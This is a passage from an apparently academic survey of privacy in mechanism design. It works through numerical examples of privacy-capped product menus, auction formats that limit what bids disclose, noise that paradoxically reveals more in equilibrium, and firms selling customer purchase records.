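Much of the recent work applies these tools to particular markets. *JSAM* (2026) covers federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending in their raw data. It sets payments by the same rule as in the example with two levels of ε, and it also chooses which devices take part. In *Privacy as Commodity* (2026), each participant reports both her cost per unit of ε and the ε she is willing to accept, and her privacy cost is the product of the two. She could lie about either number, so the auction has to make honesty the best choice for both.

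Two papers also model the buyers of the data. In *Selling Privacy in Blockchain Transactions* (2025), the buyers' payments fund refunds to users who lose privacy, and total payments must equal total refunds so that the market needs no subsidy. *Privacy Data Pricing* (2025) models an intermediary who sets prices for noisy data before the buyers respond. Stronger privacy concerns may raise those prices, but the intermediary's revenue may fall if prices rise too far.

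When a mechanism asks people to state their costs, their answers can reveal something about their data, as the section on pricing data explains. Fallah and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a person's cost is unrelated to her data. They think this is reasonable for someone who sells the rights to her medical records before she knows what they will contain. They concede that the assumption may fail for financial data, because its owners already know what it shows, and that the platform's sample could then be biased.

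## Menus and auction rules that limit what choices disclose

Shops and auction houses learn about people as a by-product of trade, because a customer who picks an item or places a bid reveals something about what it is worth to her. Unlike the data collectors in the previous section, they don't have to pay for this information. How much the customer reveals depends on the rules of the sale, so a regulator can limit disclosure by restricting the menu of items, and an auctioneer can limit it by changing which questions she asks bidders and in what order.

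### The usual menu reveals every type

Eilat and colleagues study a seller who offers a product in many qualities, such as internet connections of different speeds. A buyer's type θ is the amount she would pay per unit of quality, so buying quality q at price p gains her θq − p. The seller knows the distribution of θ in the population but not any one buyer's θ, and so offers everyone the same menu of quality–price pairs.

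Suppose the buyer's type θ is spread evenly between $10 and $20, and producing quality q costs the seller 5q² dollars. Her most profitable menu has a separate item for every type, with quality θ/5 − 2 and price θ²/10 − 10. A buyer with a θ of $15 chooses quality 1 for $12.50, and one with a θ of $16 chooses quality 1.2 for $15.60. Each purchase reveals the buyer's exact type. The privacy loss, measured as the KL divergence between the seller's posterior and prior, is infinite because her belief shrinks from a range to a single point.

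### From a cap to a minimum share of buyers

Suppose a regulator caps this divergence at κ, whichever item a buyer chooses. Buyers in the model don't mind disclosure, but the regulator acts on their behalf because many people don't realise what companies can do with their data.

Eilat and colleagues first show that the seller can do best by dividing the range of types into intervals and offering one item for each. She can merge items of the same quality and price without changing what anyone gets, and this never reveals more about buyers. If two buyers choose the same item, so does everyone whose type lies between theirs, because higher types always gain more from extra quality. Only a buyer on the border between two intervals is indifferent between items, so almost nobody has a reason to choose at random, unlike the clients in the coupon games.

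Suppose a share m of buyers chooses a certain item. When the seller sees this choice, she rules out every type outside the item's interval. The probabilities inside the interval must then add up to 1, so each of them rises by a factor of 1/m. Since the ratio of posterior to prior is 1/m for every remaining type, the divergence is

D(posterior ‖ prior) = ln(1/m) = −ln m

The certificate of good health in the earlier example had a loss of ln(1 ÷ 0.8) for the same reason, because 80% of people could have obtained one. The cap requires −ln m to be at most κ, which means that

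m ≥ e^(−κ)

So each item must attract at least a share e^(−κ) of the buyers. A regulator can check this from sales figures without knowing how types are distributed or how buyers choose. Eilat and colleagues compare the rule with the US government's practice of publishing statistics only for groups that contain a minimum number of people or firms. They also show that a family of other divergences leads to a minimum share in the same way.

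The regulator needs to know what the seller knew before the sale. If the seller knew each buyer's postcode, her prior is specific to that postcode, so the regulator should calculate the share of buyers who choose each item within each postcode. An item that a third of the country buys may attract only one buyer in a hundred in a poor district, so choosing it there reveals much more.

The rule also doesn't give buyers deniability. The cap keeps the intervals wide, but only buyers in an interval ever choose its item, so the seller knows for certain which interval each buyer belongs to. The privacy level of a buyer's strategy is therefore still infinite.

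### A cap of ln 3

If κ is ln 3, or about 1.10, at least a third of buyers must choose each item, so the menu can have at most three items. The seller always earns more by splitting an interval in two if the cap allows it. Because types are evenly spread and the cost is quadratic here, the profit she loses by grouping types is proportional to the sum of the cubes of the intervals' widths. This sum is smallest when the three intervals are equally wide, which gives the following menu.

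| Buyer's value per unit of quality | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 to $13.33 | 0.33 | $3.33 |
| $13.33 to $16.67 | 1.00 | $12.22 |
| $16.67 to $20.00 | 1.67 | $23.33 |

If the regulator relaxes the cap κ, nothing changes until it reaches ln 4, when the menu can include a fourth item. Until then, the buyer's loss stays at ln 3, below the cap.

With other distributions, the groups can differ in size. For example, if high types are more common than low ones and the density of types is log-concave, the best menu has smaller groups at the bottom. The seller then learns more about people who care little about quality, because she gains less from telling high types apart.

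### Who gains and who loses

The table shows the average outcome per buyer for different caps in the same example.

| Cap κ | Items | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.69 to 1.10 | 2 | $6.25 | $3.75 | $10.00 |
| 1.10 to 1.39 | 3 | $6.48 | $3.52 | $10.00 |
| No cap | Unlimited | $6.67 | $3.33 | $10.00 |

The cap of ln 3 costs the seller only 19 cents per buyer, or about 3% of her profit. Even with two items, she keeps 94% of her profit.

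A tighter cap can never raise the seller's profit, since it only removes options. Eilat and colleagues prove that buyers as a group gain the most when everyone gets the same item and the least when there is no cap, even though a coarse menu gives many buyers a quality that doesn't suit them. The seller normally keeps the quality of the cheaper items low so that high types won't choose them. When she has to offer a single item, low types get better quality, and higher types also benefit because they pay the same price as low types.

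This result requires that the seller wants to serve everyone, that the marginal cost of quality rises at a constant or increasing rate, and that the distribution of types has an increasing hazard rate, a common assumption that many standard distributions satisfy. The result compares only the two extremes, so it doesn't show that buyers gain from each tightening of the cap.

A cap can raise or lower the total gain of buyers and seller. With quadratic costs, the total is highest under the strictest cap if high types are more common than low ones, and highest without a cap if low types are more common. In the second case, a regulator who protects buyers' privacy makes them better off but reduces the total. In the example, high and low types are equally common, so the cap only moves money from the seller to the buyers.

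The first condition matters. If types ran from $0 to $20 instead, the seller would, without a cap, serve only the half of the population with θ above $10. Not buying is also an action, so the group that buys nothing must be large enough too.

| Cap κ | Who buys | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ln 2 | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| ln 2 | Top half, one item | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| ln 3 | Top third, one item | $2.96 | $1.48 |
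| No cap | Top half, many items | $3.33 | $1.67 |

These figures are averages over the whole population and follow from Eilat and colleagues' solution for this case. With a cap of ln 3, the seller does best to offer a single item for $17.78, which prices out a sixth of the population. Both sides are then worse off than without a cap. The cap of ln 2 helps buyers, but a stricter cap ends trade, because the seller would have to sell the same item to everyone, including people who would pay nothing for it.

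### A cap on the average loss

A regulator could instead cap the average loss over all buyers, which is the sum of −m ln m over the items. The seller can then reveal a lot about a few people if she reveals less about the rest. Unlike under the first cap, she always reaches the limit, because until then she can profit by splitting off a group small enough to stay within it.

Suppose θ runs from $10 to $20 again and κ is 1. Under a cap on the largest loss, each item would need at least 37% of buyers, so the menu would have two items. Under a cap on the average loss, the best menu has three items, which 43%, 43% and 14% of buyers choose. This raises profit from $6.25 to $6.40 per buyer, but the smallest group's loss is 1.97, almost twice the cap. The seller's profit doesn't depend on which group is the small one, so the small group could be the buyers who would pay the most. Eilat and colleagues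 prove that the best menu under a cap on the average never has more than one very small group.

### What bids disclose

An auction's outcome depends on what several people know, and they may want to hide it from one another as well as from the auctioneer. In a second-price auction, each bidder does best by bidding her true value if the bid doesn't affect her later dealings. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2025) recounts a 1990 objection by Rothkopf and colleagues that it usually does. A company that wins an oil lease, for example, still has to negotiate with drilling contractors and rig owners, and a truthful bid would show them exactly how much it could afford to concede. The bid could also show rivals how much better the company's technology is. Disclosure can hurt the auctioneer too. After a second-price auction for radio spectrum in New Zealand, the public could see how much more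 the winner had been willing to pay than it actually paid, and the government faced criticism.

Auction formats disclose different things even when the winner and the price are the same. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal value a painting at $90, $60 and $30. Each knows their own value, but knows only that the others' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so in equilibrium each person bids two thirds of their value, and Ann wins with a bid of $60. In a second-price auction, she bids $90 and pays Ben's bid, which is also $60.

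An auctioneer can also reach these outcomes with a moving price. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, which gives the same result as a second-price auction. In a descending auction, the price falls until someone claims the item, which gives the same result as a first-price auction.

| Format | What the auctioneer learns | What the losers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid second-price | All three values | The winner's value is higher than theirs |
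| Ascending | Ben's and Cal's values, and that Ann's is above $60 | The winner's value is higher than theirs |
| Sealed-bid first-price | All three values | The winner's value is higher than theirs |
| Descending | Ann's value, and that the others are lower | The winner's value is $90 |

This assumes that the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately and doesn't announce the price paid. In a saleroom, everyone could see Ben and Cal drop out of the ascending auction. The table also leaves out how the fear of disclosure changes bids. Gao and Tang exclude this effect because it depends on what happens after the auction.

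### Contextual privacy

Haupt and Hitzig ask whether an auctioneer can learn only what the outcome requires. A mechanism violates a person's contextual privacy if it distinguishes between two of her possible types that would have led to the same outcome, given everyone else's types. In the sealed-bid second-price auction, the auctioneer learns that Cal's value is $30, but Ann would still have won and paid $60 if it had been $20. The auctioneer also learns that Ann's value is $90, but the outcome would have been the same at $80. Only Ben's exact value matters, because it sets the price.

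The descending auction has no such violations, because the auctioneer learns only who won and at what price. In an early version of their paper, Haupt and Hitzig prove that the first-price rule is the only one with this property among auctions that sell to the highest bidder at a price set by the bid of a given rank, such as the highest or second highest.

No way of questioning bidders one at a time avoids every violation under the second-price rule. Suppose Ben and Cal both value the painting at $60. If only one of them valued it at $30 instead, Ann would still pay $60, but if both did, she would pay $30. The auctioneer therefore has to ask at least one of them whether his value is $60 or $30. His answer discloses something that made no difference to what Ann pays, given the other's value.

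Haupt and Hitzig prove that this problem arises whenever several people together could change the outcome but none of them could do so alone. In a three-person majority vote where everyone prefers the same option, a planner can stop after asking two voters. Each of their answers was unnecessary, because the other two voters would have decided the result anyway. Haupt and Hitzig's *Supplemental Appendix* gives a similar example with two homeowners who should swap houses only if both want to. If neither does, the first refusal settles the matter, but it was also unnecessary, because the other owner would have refused too.

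The designer therefore has to decide whose privacy to protect and question those people as late as possible. Haupt and Hitzig propose an ascending-join auction that does this for the second-price rule. It starts with two bidders, and whenever one drops out, the next joins at the current price. If Ann and Ben go first, Ben drops out at $60. The auctioneer then asks Cal only whether his value is above $60, so she never learns that it is $30, and she doesn't learn Ann's exact value either.

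Other designs protect the losers instead of the winner. In the simplest one, the price starts high and falls past Ann's value to Ben's, so the auctioneer learns both values but only an upper limit on each other bidder's value. Haupt and Hitzig's refinement, overdescending-join, also delays some questions so that some winners needn't reveal their exact values either.

### Hiding who answered

These limits apply when the auctioneer knows who gave each answer. A trusted third party could collect all the bids and report only the outcome, and cryptography can do the same. Haupt and Hitzig also describe a low-technology solution in which every bidder, for each possible price, puts a yes or no in an unmarked envelope to say whether their value is higher. The auctioneer opens the envelopes one price at a time, starting with the lowest, until she reaches a price where only one envelope contains a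 yes. She then announces that price, and the winner comes forward.

In the example, she stops at $60, where only Ann's answer is yes. She has learned that one bidder has a value of $30, but not which one, and she can return the unopened envelopes to prove that she didn't look at the rest. This works only if the two highest values differ and nobody can trace an envelope to a bidder.

### Privacy from the auctioneer or from rivals

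Gao and Tang show that limiting what the auctioneer learns about bids can reveal more to other bidders. Suppose Ann and Ben each bid either $50 or nothing, and Ann wins ties. Once the auctioneer learns that Ann bids $50, Ann is sure to win, so the auctioneer doesn't need Ben's bid. Asking Ben anyway would give the auctioneer unnecessary information, but not asking lets Ben infer that Ann bid $50. If he had been asked and had bid nothing, he would have known only that he lost.

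The same conflict provably arises under any rule where a person's answer sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't, and the outcome alone doesn't let her tell these cases apart. The auctioneer must then either ask unnecessary questions or reveal something by not asking. This result covers auctioneers who question bidders one at a time and use no cryptography, trusted mediator or random choices.

Gao and Tang say an auction format is on the privacy frontier if every other format that has the same outcomes and reveals less to one person reveals more to another. The ascending, descending and sealed-bid first-price auctions are all on the frontier. The sealed-bid second-price auction is not, because the ascending auction has the same outcomes but hides the winner's exact value from the auctioneer and reveals nothing more to the bidders. In both of these formats, Ann learns from the price she pays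 that the second-highest value is $60.

The auctioneer learns less from an ascending-join auction than from an ascending one, but when she first asks Cal about a price of $60, he can infer that an earlier bidder has just dropped out at that price. Gao and Tang suggest that hiding information from rivals may matter more in a one-off procurement contract, while hiding it from the auctioneer may matter more in repeated advertising auctions, where she can use past bids to set later minimum prices.

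Gao and Tang also design a format that protects one chosen bidder's privacy from everyone. Suppose Ben is the chosen bidder. Ann and Cal submit sealed first-price bids of $60 and $20, and the auctioneer then offers Ben a falling price without telling him that she will stop at $60. He would have claimed the painting at $40, so he never speaks up, and Ann wins. The auctioneer learns only that he would not have paid $60 or more, and the other bidders learn only that he lost. If he had won, the auctioneer would have learned his value, and the others only that someone had beaten them.

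### When bids leak during the auction

In the auctions described so far, each bidder sees only what the auctioneer shows them. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies designers who can't control what participants see. For example, bidders in an online auction may intercept one another's bids, and fast traders on a blockchain can see other people's pending transactions and act first.

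Suppose Ann and Ben are the only bidders in a sealed-bid first-price auction for a painting worth $90 to her and $60 to him. In equilibrium each bids half of their value, so Ann bids $45. If Ben sees her bid before he submits his own, he can bid $46 and win, even though the painting is worth more to her. In a second-price auction, Ann bids $90, and seeing her bid gives Ben no reason to change his own bid of $60.

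Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium leakage-proof if no player's action depends on leaked information. They prove that, once the parts of a game that play never reaches are removed, the game can deliver a given set of expected payoffs under every possible pattern of leaks only if it has a leakage-proof equilibrium that delivers them. Second-price and ascending auctions are leakage-proof. A descending auction can be too, if the auctioneer offers each price to one bidder at a time, so that there is never a simultaneous action to leak. First-price and descending auctions, which are equivalent without leaks, can therefore differ with them.

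When a seller has a single item, there is always a leakage-proof auction that earns as much as the best auction would if nothing leaked. When bidders want several units, leakage-proof auctions sometimes earn more than any auction in which each bidder has a best strategy whatever the others do, but they can't always earn as much as the best auction would without leaks.

A leakage-proof auction isn't necessarily private. If Ben sees Ann's bid in a sealed-bid second-price auction, the result doesn't change, but he learns that the painting is worth $90 to her and can use this the next time they compete or negotiate.

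## Why hiding actions can reveal more

In a second-price auction, a leaked bid gives nobody a reason to bid differently. In many other settings, people change their behaviour when they know that others are watching and will respond. If a regulator adds noise to what the observers see, people have less reason to disguise what they want. Their actions then become a better guide to their types, so the observers can learn more despite the noise.

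*The Strange Case of Privacy in Equilibrium Models* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2015) shows this in a model of targeted advertising. Consumers in the model care only about which advertisement they see, not about what the advertiser knows about them.

### A purchase that affects a credit offer

Suppose a shop sells headphones, and a lender advertises credit cards to people who visit the shop. The visitors value the headphones at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. A visitor's percentage chance of being creditworthy equals the dollar amount at which she values the headphones, so someone who values them at $70 has a 70% chance. The lender wants to offer a low-rate card to creditworthy visitors and a high-rate card to the others. The low-rate card is worth $100 more than the high-rate card to every visitor.

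1. The shop sets a price p, which the lender doesn't see.
2. A visitor buys the headphones or leaves without them.
3. The lender receives a signal, either "bought" or "didn't buy". It is correct with probability q and reversed otherwise, so its ε is that of randomized response.
4. The lender updates its belief that she is creditworthy and offers her one of the cards.

If the lender offers the low-rate card only after a "bought" signal, buying the headphones raises a visitor's chance of getting that card from 1 − q to q. This is worth (2q − 1) × $100 to her, so she buys if her value v is high enough that

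v ≥ p − (2q − 1) × $100

Suppose q is 75%. Buying is then worth an extra $50, and at a price of $75 everyone who values the headphones at $25 or more buys them. A woman who values them at $30 overpays by $45 to improve her chance of the better card. Unlike the clients in the coupon games, she doesn't randomize, but her purchase also makes her harder to tell apart from other types.

The shop benefits from this. Without the lender, it would charge $50 and sell to half the visitors. With the lender, its best price is q × $100, and a share q of visitors buy.

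### More noise, more information

Cummings and colleagues' formulas give the lender's belief that a visitor is creditworthy after each signal:

- after "bought": (1 − 3q + 5q² − 2q³) ÷ (2 − 4q + 4q²)
- after "didn't buy": (3 − 2q) ÷ 4

Before the signal, the lender's belief is 50%. The table shows how the outcome changes with the signal's accuracy when the lender gains equally from every correct offer.

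| Accuracy q | ε | Price | Belief after "bought" | Belief after "didn't buy" | Mutual information | Correct offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | $60 | 54.6% | 45.0% | 0.005 | 54.8% |
| 80% | 1.39 | $80 | 57.1% | 35.0% | 0.021 | 59.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | $90 | 54.4% | 30.0% | 0.018 | 57.2% |
| 99% | 4.60 | $99 | 50.5% | 25.5% | 0.003 | 51.0% |
| 100% | Infinite | $100 | 50.0% | – | 0 | 50.0% |

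If a regulator lowers the accuracy from 99% to 80%, the mutual information between a visitor's creditworthiness and the signal rises more than eightfold. The lender also makes more correct offers, so it would welcome the rule.

With a perfectly accurate signal, everyone buys the headphones, even people who have no use for them, because the purchase secures a card worth $100. A purchase then reveals nothing. Noise makes buying a less reliable way to get the better card, so people who value the headphones least stop buying them, and a purchase becomes evidence of creditworthiness again. Too much noise hides that evidence, so the lender learns the most at an intermediate level of noise.

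The result depends on visitors adjusting their behaviour to the noise. Suppose the accuracy is 80%, and the regulator removes all the noise without anyone noticing. The same 80% of visitors still buy, and the lender's belief is 60% after a purchase and 10% after a refusal. The mutual information rises from 0.021 to 0.090. Cummings and colleagues prove that, if behaviour is fixed, a more accurate signal always moves the lender's two beliefs further apart.

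Differential privacy still holds throughout. At an accuracy of 80%, it guarantees that the signal changes the odds of creditworthiness by at most a factor of 4, and the largest actual change is a factor of 1.9. At 99%, the limit is 99 and the largest actual change is 2.9. The noise lowers the limit, but visitors' behaviour had already kept the change far below it. By contrast, a fixed cap on what a seller learns, like the one Eilat and colleagues study, applies to beliefs after people have adjusted, so tightening it can't have this effect.

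Lowering the accuracy from 99% to 80% raises the average amount of information revealed but shrinks the largest change in the odds, so the choice of measure also matters. A "didn't buy" signal is more revealing at 99% than at 80%, but only 2% of visitors produce one at 99%.

Cummings and colleagues describe these effects as generally robust to the choice of parameters, but the effects need a strong incentive to hide. If the better card were worth only $50 more, a quarter of visitors would still refuse the headphones under a perfectly accurate signal. The mutual information would fall from 0.103 at 100% accuracy to 0.065 at 90%, so noise would reduce what the lender learns.

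### Who gains from the noise

Visitors can gain even when the lender learns more. In the headphones example, a visitor's average gain, including the value of the better card, is (1 − q + q²/2) × $100, where q is the signal's accuracy. It rises from $50 at an accuracy of 100% to $52 at 80%, and it approaches $62.50 as the signal becomes pure noise. An accurate signal lets the shop charge people for looking creditworthy, so its profit per visitor, q² × $100, falls as accuracy drops, from $100 to $64 and then towards $25.

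The 2015 paper states that consumers do best without any privacy in this example. Cummings's 2017 thesis, *The Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, includes a later version of the paper and finds instead that they do best with full privacy.

However, the thesis also shows that privacy can hurt consumers under other assumptions. Suppose values for the headphones follow an exponential distribution with an average of $50, and the better card is worth $50 more. The shop's best price is then $50 however accurate the signal is, so the shop doesn't capture the extra value of a more accurate signal. If the lender still makes different offers after the two signals, the average visitor gains $50 at an accuracy of 100% but only about $43.50 at 80%, because the noise sometimes prevents buyers from getting the better card.

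### Sudden changes

A small change in noise can also change the lender's whole policy. Suppose the lender gains slightly more from a correct low-rate offer than from a correct high-rate one, so it offers the low-rate card whenever its belief is above 45%. If the accuracy is below 60%, its belief stays above 45% after either signal, so everyone gets the low-rate card. The headphones cost $50, and the average visitor gains $112.50.

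Just above 60%, a "didn't buy" signal changes the offer. The price jumps to $60, 48% of visitors get the high-rate card, and the average gain falls to $58, so a tiny loss of privacy costs visitors almost half of their gain.

The jump can also go the other way, so that visitors benefit from losing some privacy. If the lender requires a belief above 55%, everyone gets the high-rate card at low accuracies, and the average gain is $12.50. At accuracies between about 61% and 88%, the lender offers the better card after a "bought" signal, and the average gain at 61% is about $58.

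Above 88% accuracy, there is no equilibrium of the kind Cummings and colleagues consider. If the lender trusted the signal, so many people would buy that a "bought" signal would no longer convince the lender. But if the lender ignored the signal, people would buy only if they wanted the headphones, and a "bought" signal would be convincing again. For other parameters, two equilibria exist at the same accuracy, so the level of noise alone doesn't determine the outcome.

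### Hiding a purchase from the seller

A seller can also use its own records against returning customers. Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman (2012), in *Hide and seek*, study what happens when customers can hide a purchase, for example by deleting cookies or using a temporary email address. Their working paper, *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, solves the case where customers' values are evenly spread.

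One seller offers the same product in two periods. Each customer values it at the same amount, between $0 and $100, in both periods. After the first period, a buyer can pay to remain anonymous, which makes her look like someone who hasn't bought. The seller then sets one price for customers it recognises and another for everyone else, and can't commit to these prices in advance. The table shows the results if nobody discounts the second period, with profits and gains averaged over all customers.

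| Cost of anonymity | First price | Second price if recognised | Second price if not | Buyers who hide | Seller's profit | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50.00 | – | $50.00 | 100% | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| $10 | $42.50 | $52.50 | $42.50 | 68% | $46.13 | $27.81 |
| $28.57 | $28.57 | $57.14 | $28.57 | 0% | $44.90 | $34.69 |
| $30 or more | $30.00 | $60.00 | $30.00 | 0% | $45.00 | $32.50 |

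When anonymity is free, every buyer hides, because the seller would charge her at least as much if it recognised her. But the anonymous group then includes everyone who values the product highly, so the seller has no reason to offer that group a low price. Each buyer is too small to affect prices, so she ignores the harm her hiding does to others. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

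When hiding is expensive, customers know that an early purchase will raise their later price, so the seller has to cut its first price to attract them. If hiding costs $28.57, even a customer who buys twice and is recognised pays $85.71 in total, compared with $100 when hiding is free. The seller would prefer to promise not to use its records, but it can't make that promise credible. When hiding is free, customers hide their purchases, so the seller has no records of them to use.

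Customers do best when anonymity has an intermediate cost. At a higher cost, nobody hides, but the option still helps customers because it limits the gap between the seller's two prices. They would therefore benefit if hiding became easier.

These results also depend on a seller with no competitors and on customers who foresee how it will set later prices. Conitzer and colleagues leave out the value people place on privacy for its own sake and harms beyond prices, such as an employer getting someone's medical records. Their model shows that free anonymity can raise prices, but it can't show that people would be better off without privacy overall.

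### Selling a customer list

Taylor (2004), in *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information*, studies a firm that can sell its purchase records to a second firm with a different product. Neither firm has competitors. Each customer has either a high or a low value for each product, and a customer with a high value for one is more likely to have a high value for the other.

Suppose a high value is $100 and a low value is $45. Half of the customers have an 80% chance of a high value for each product, and the other half have a 20% chance. A firm that knows nothing about its customers charges $100 and sells to half of them, earning $50 per customer, whereas charging $45 would earn it $45. But someone who bought the first product at $100 has a 68% chance of a high value for the second, while someone who refused it has only a 32% chance. With the list, the second firm would charge earlier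 buyers $100 and everyone else $45.

| | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's revenue, including the list | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm can't sell the list | $100 | $100 | $50.00 | $0 |
| It can, and customers don't foresee it | $100 | $100 or $45 | $56.50 | $8.80 |
| It can, and customers foresee it | $45 | $100 | $45.00 | $27.50 |

The second firm's revenue, after it pays for the list, is $50 in every row because Taylor assumes that the first firm can charge the list's full value. That value is $6.50 per customer if nobody foresees the sale.

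Customers who foresee the sale have a reason to refuse the first product at a high price, so that the second firm will think they have low values. Enough of them would refuse that the first firm earns more by charging $45. Everyone then buys, so the list contains no useful information. Taylor shows that the list is always worthless when customers foresee its sale. Being able to sell it never raises the first firm's profit and often lowers it.

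But foresight doesn't always help customers. If the low value is $40, the first firm still charges $100 when customers foresee the sale. About a fifth of those who value both products highly refuse the first product. This costs the firm $6.67 per customer, and no customer gains.

Customers who don't foresee the sale of the list can be badly hurt by it. If the low value is $52, firms without a list charge everyone $52, and the average customer gains $48 over the two purchases. When the first firm can sell the list, it raises its price to $100, because the higher price separates customers with high values from the rest and makes the list worth buying. The average gain falls to about $7.70. A ban on selling the list would protect these customers, but it would make the customers in the table worse off. Whether a ban helps customers depends on demand and on how much they know about the sale of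 their data.

### When a seller prefers to keep its records private

Taylor's first firm can't promise to keep its list private. Calzolari and Pavan (2006), in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, consider a seller that can commit to any disclosure policy, including one that gives a second seller only a noisy signal about its customers. They prove that if three conditions hold, the first seller does best to disclose nothing, however much the second seller would pay. If any one of them fails, disclosure can be more profitable, even if the second seller pays nothing for it.

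- The first seller has no direct interest in the second seller's trade. If its income depends on the second seller's sales, it may disclose information in order to change them.
- Customers who value the first product more also tend to value the second more. If the products appeal to opposite tastes, disclosure can reduce the discounts that the first seller needs to offer.
- What a customer would pay for the second product doesn't depend on whether she bought the first. If a piece of software is more useful with a certain operating system, for example, the seller of the operating system may want the software company to know who bought it, so that those customers get a lower price for the software.

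Calzolari and Pavan show that when the conditions hold, disclosure costs the first seller more than it brings in. The first seller could charge the second seller for the information, or charge customers more if disclosure would bring them a discount later. But a customer with a high value would expect to lose from revealing it, so the first seller would have to offer her a better deal.

When the conditions fail, customers can gain from disclosure through personal discounts, and in some cases both sellers and the customers are at least as well off as with full privacy. Disclosure has an ambiguous effect on the total gain because it makes the second sale more efficient but may distort the first.

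These results require customers to believe the seller's policy. Taylor gives the example of Toysmart, an online retailer that had promised never to share its customers' information with a third party. When Toysmart went bankrupt in 2000, its creditors considered the customer list one of its most valuable assets, and only a legal challenge by the US Federal Trade Commission prevented the list from being sold.
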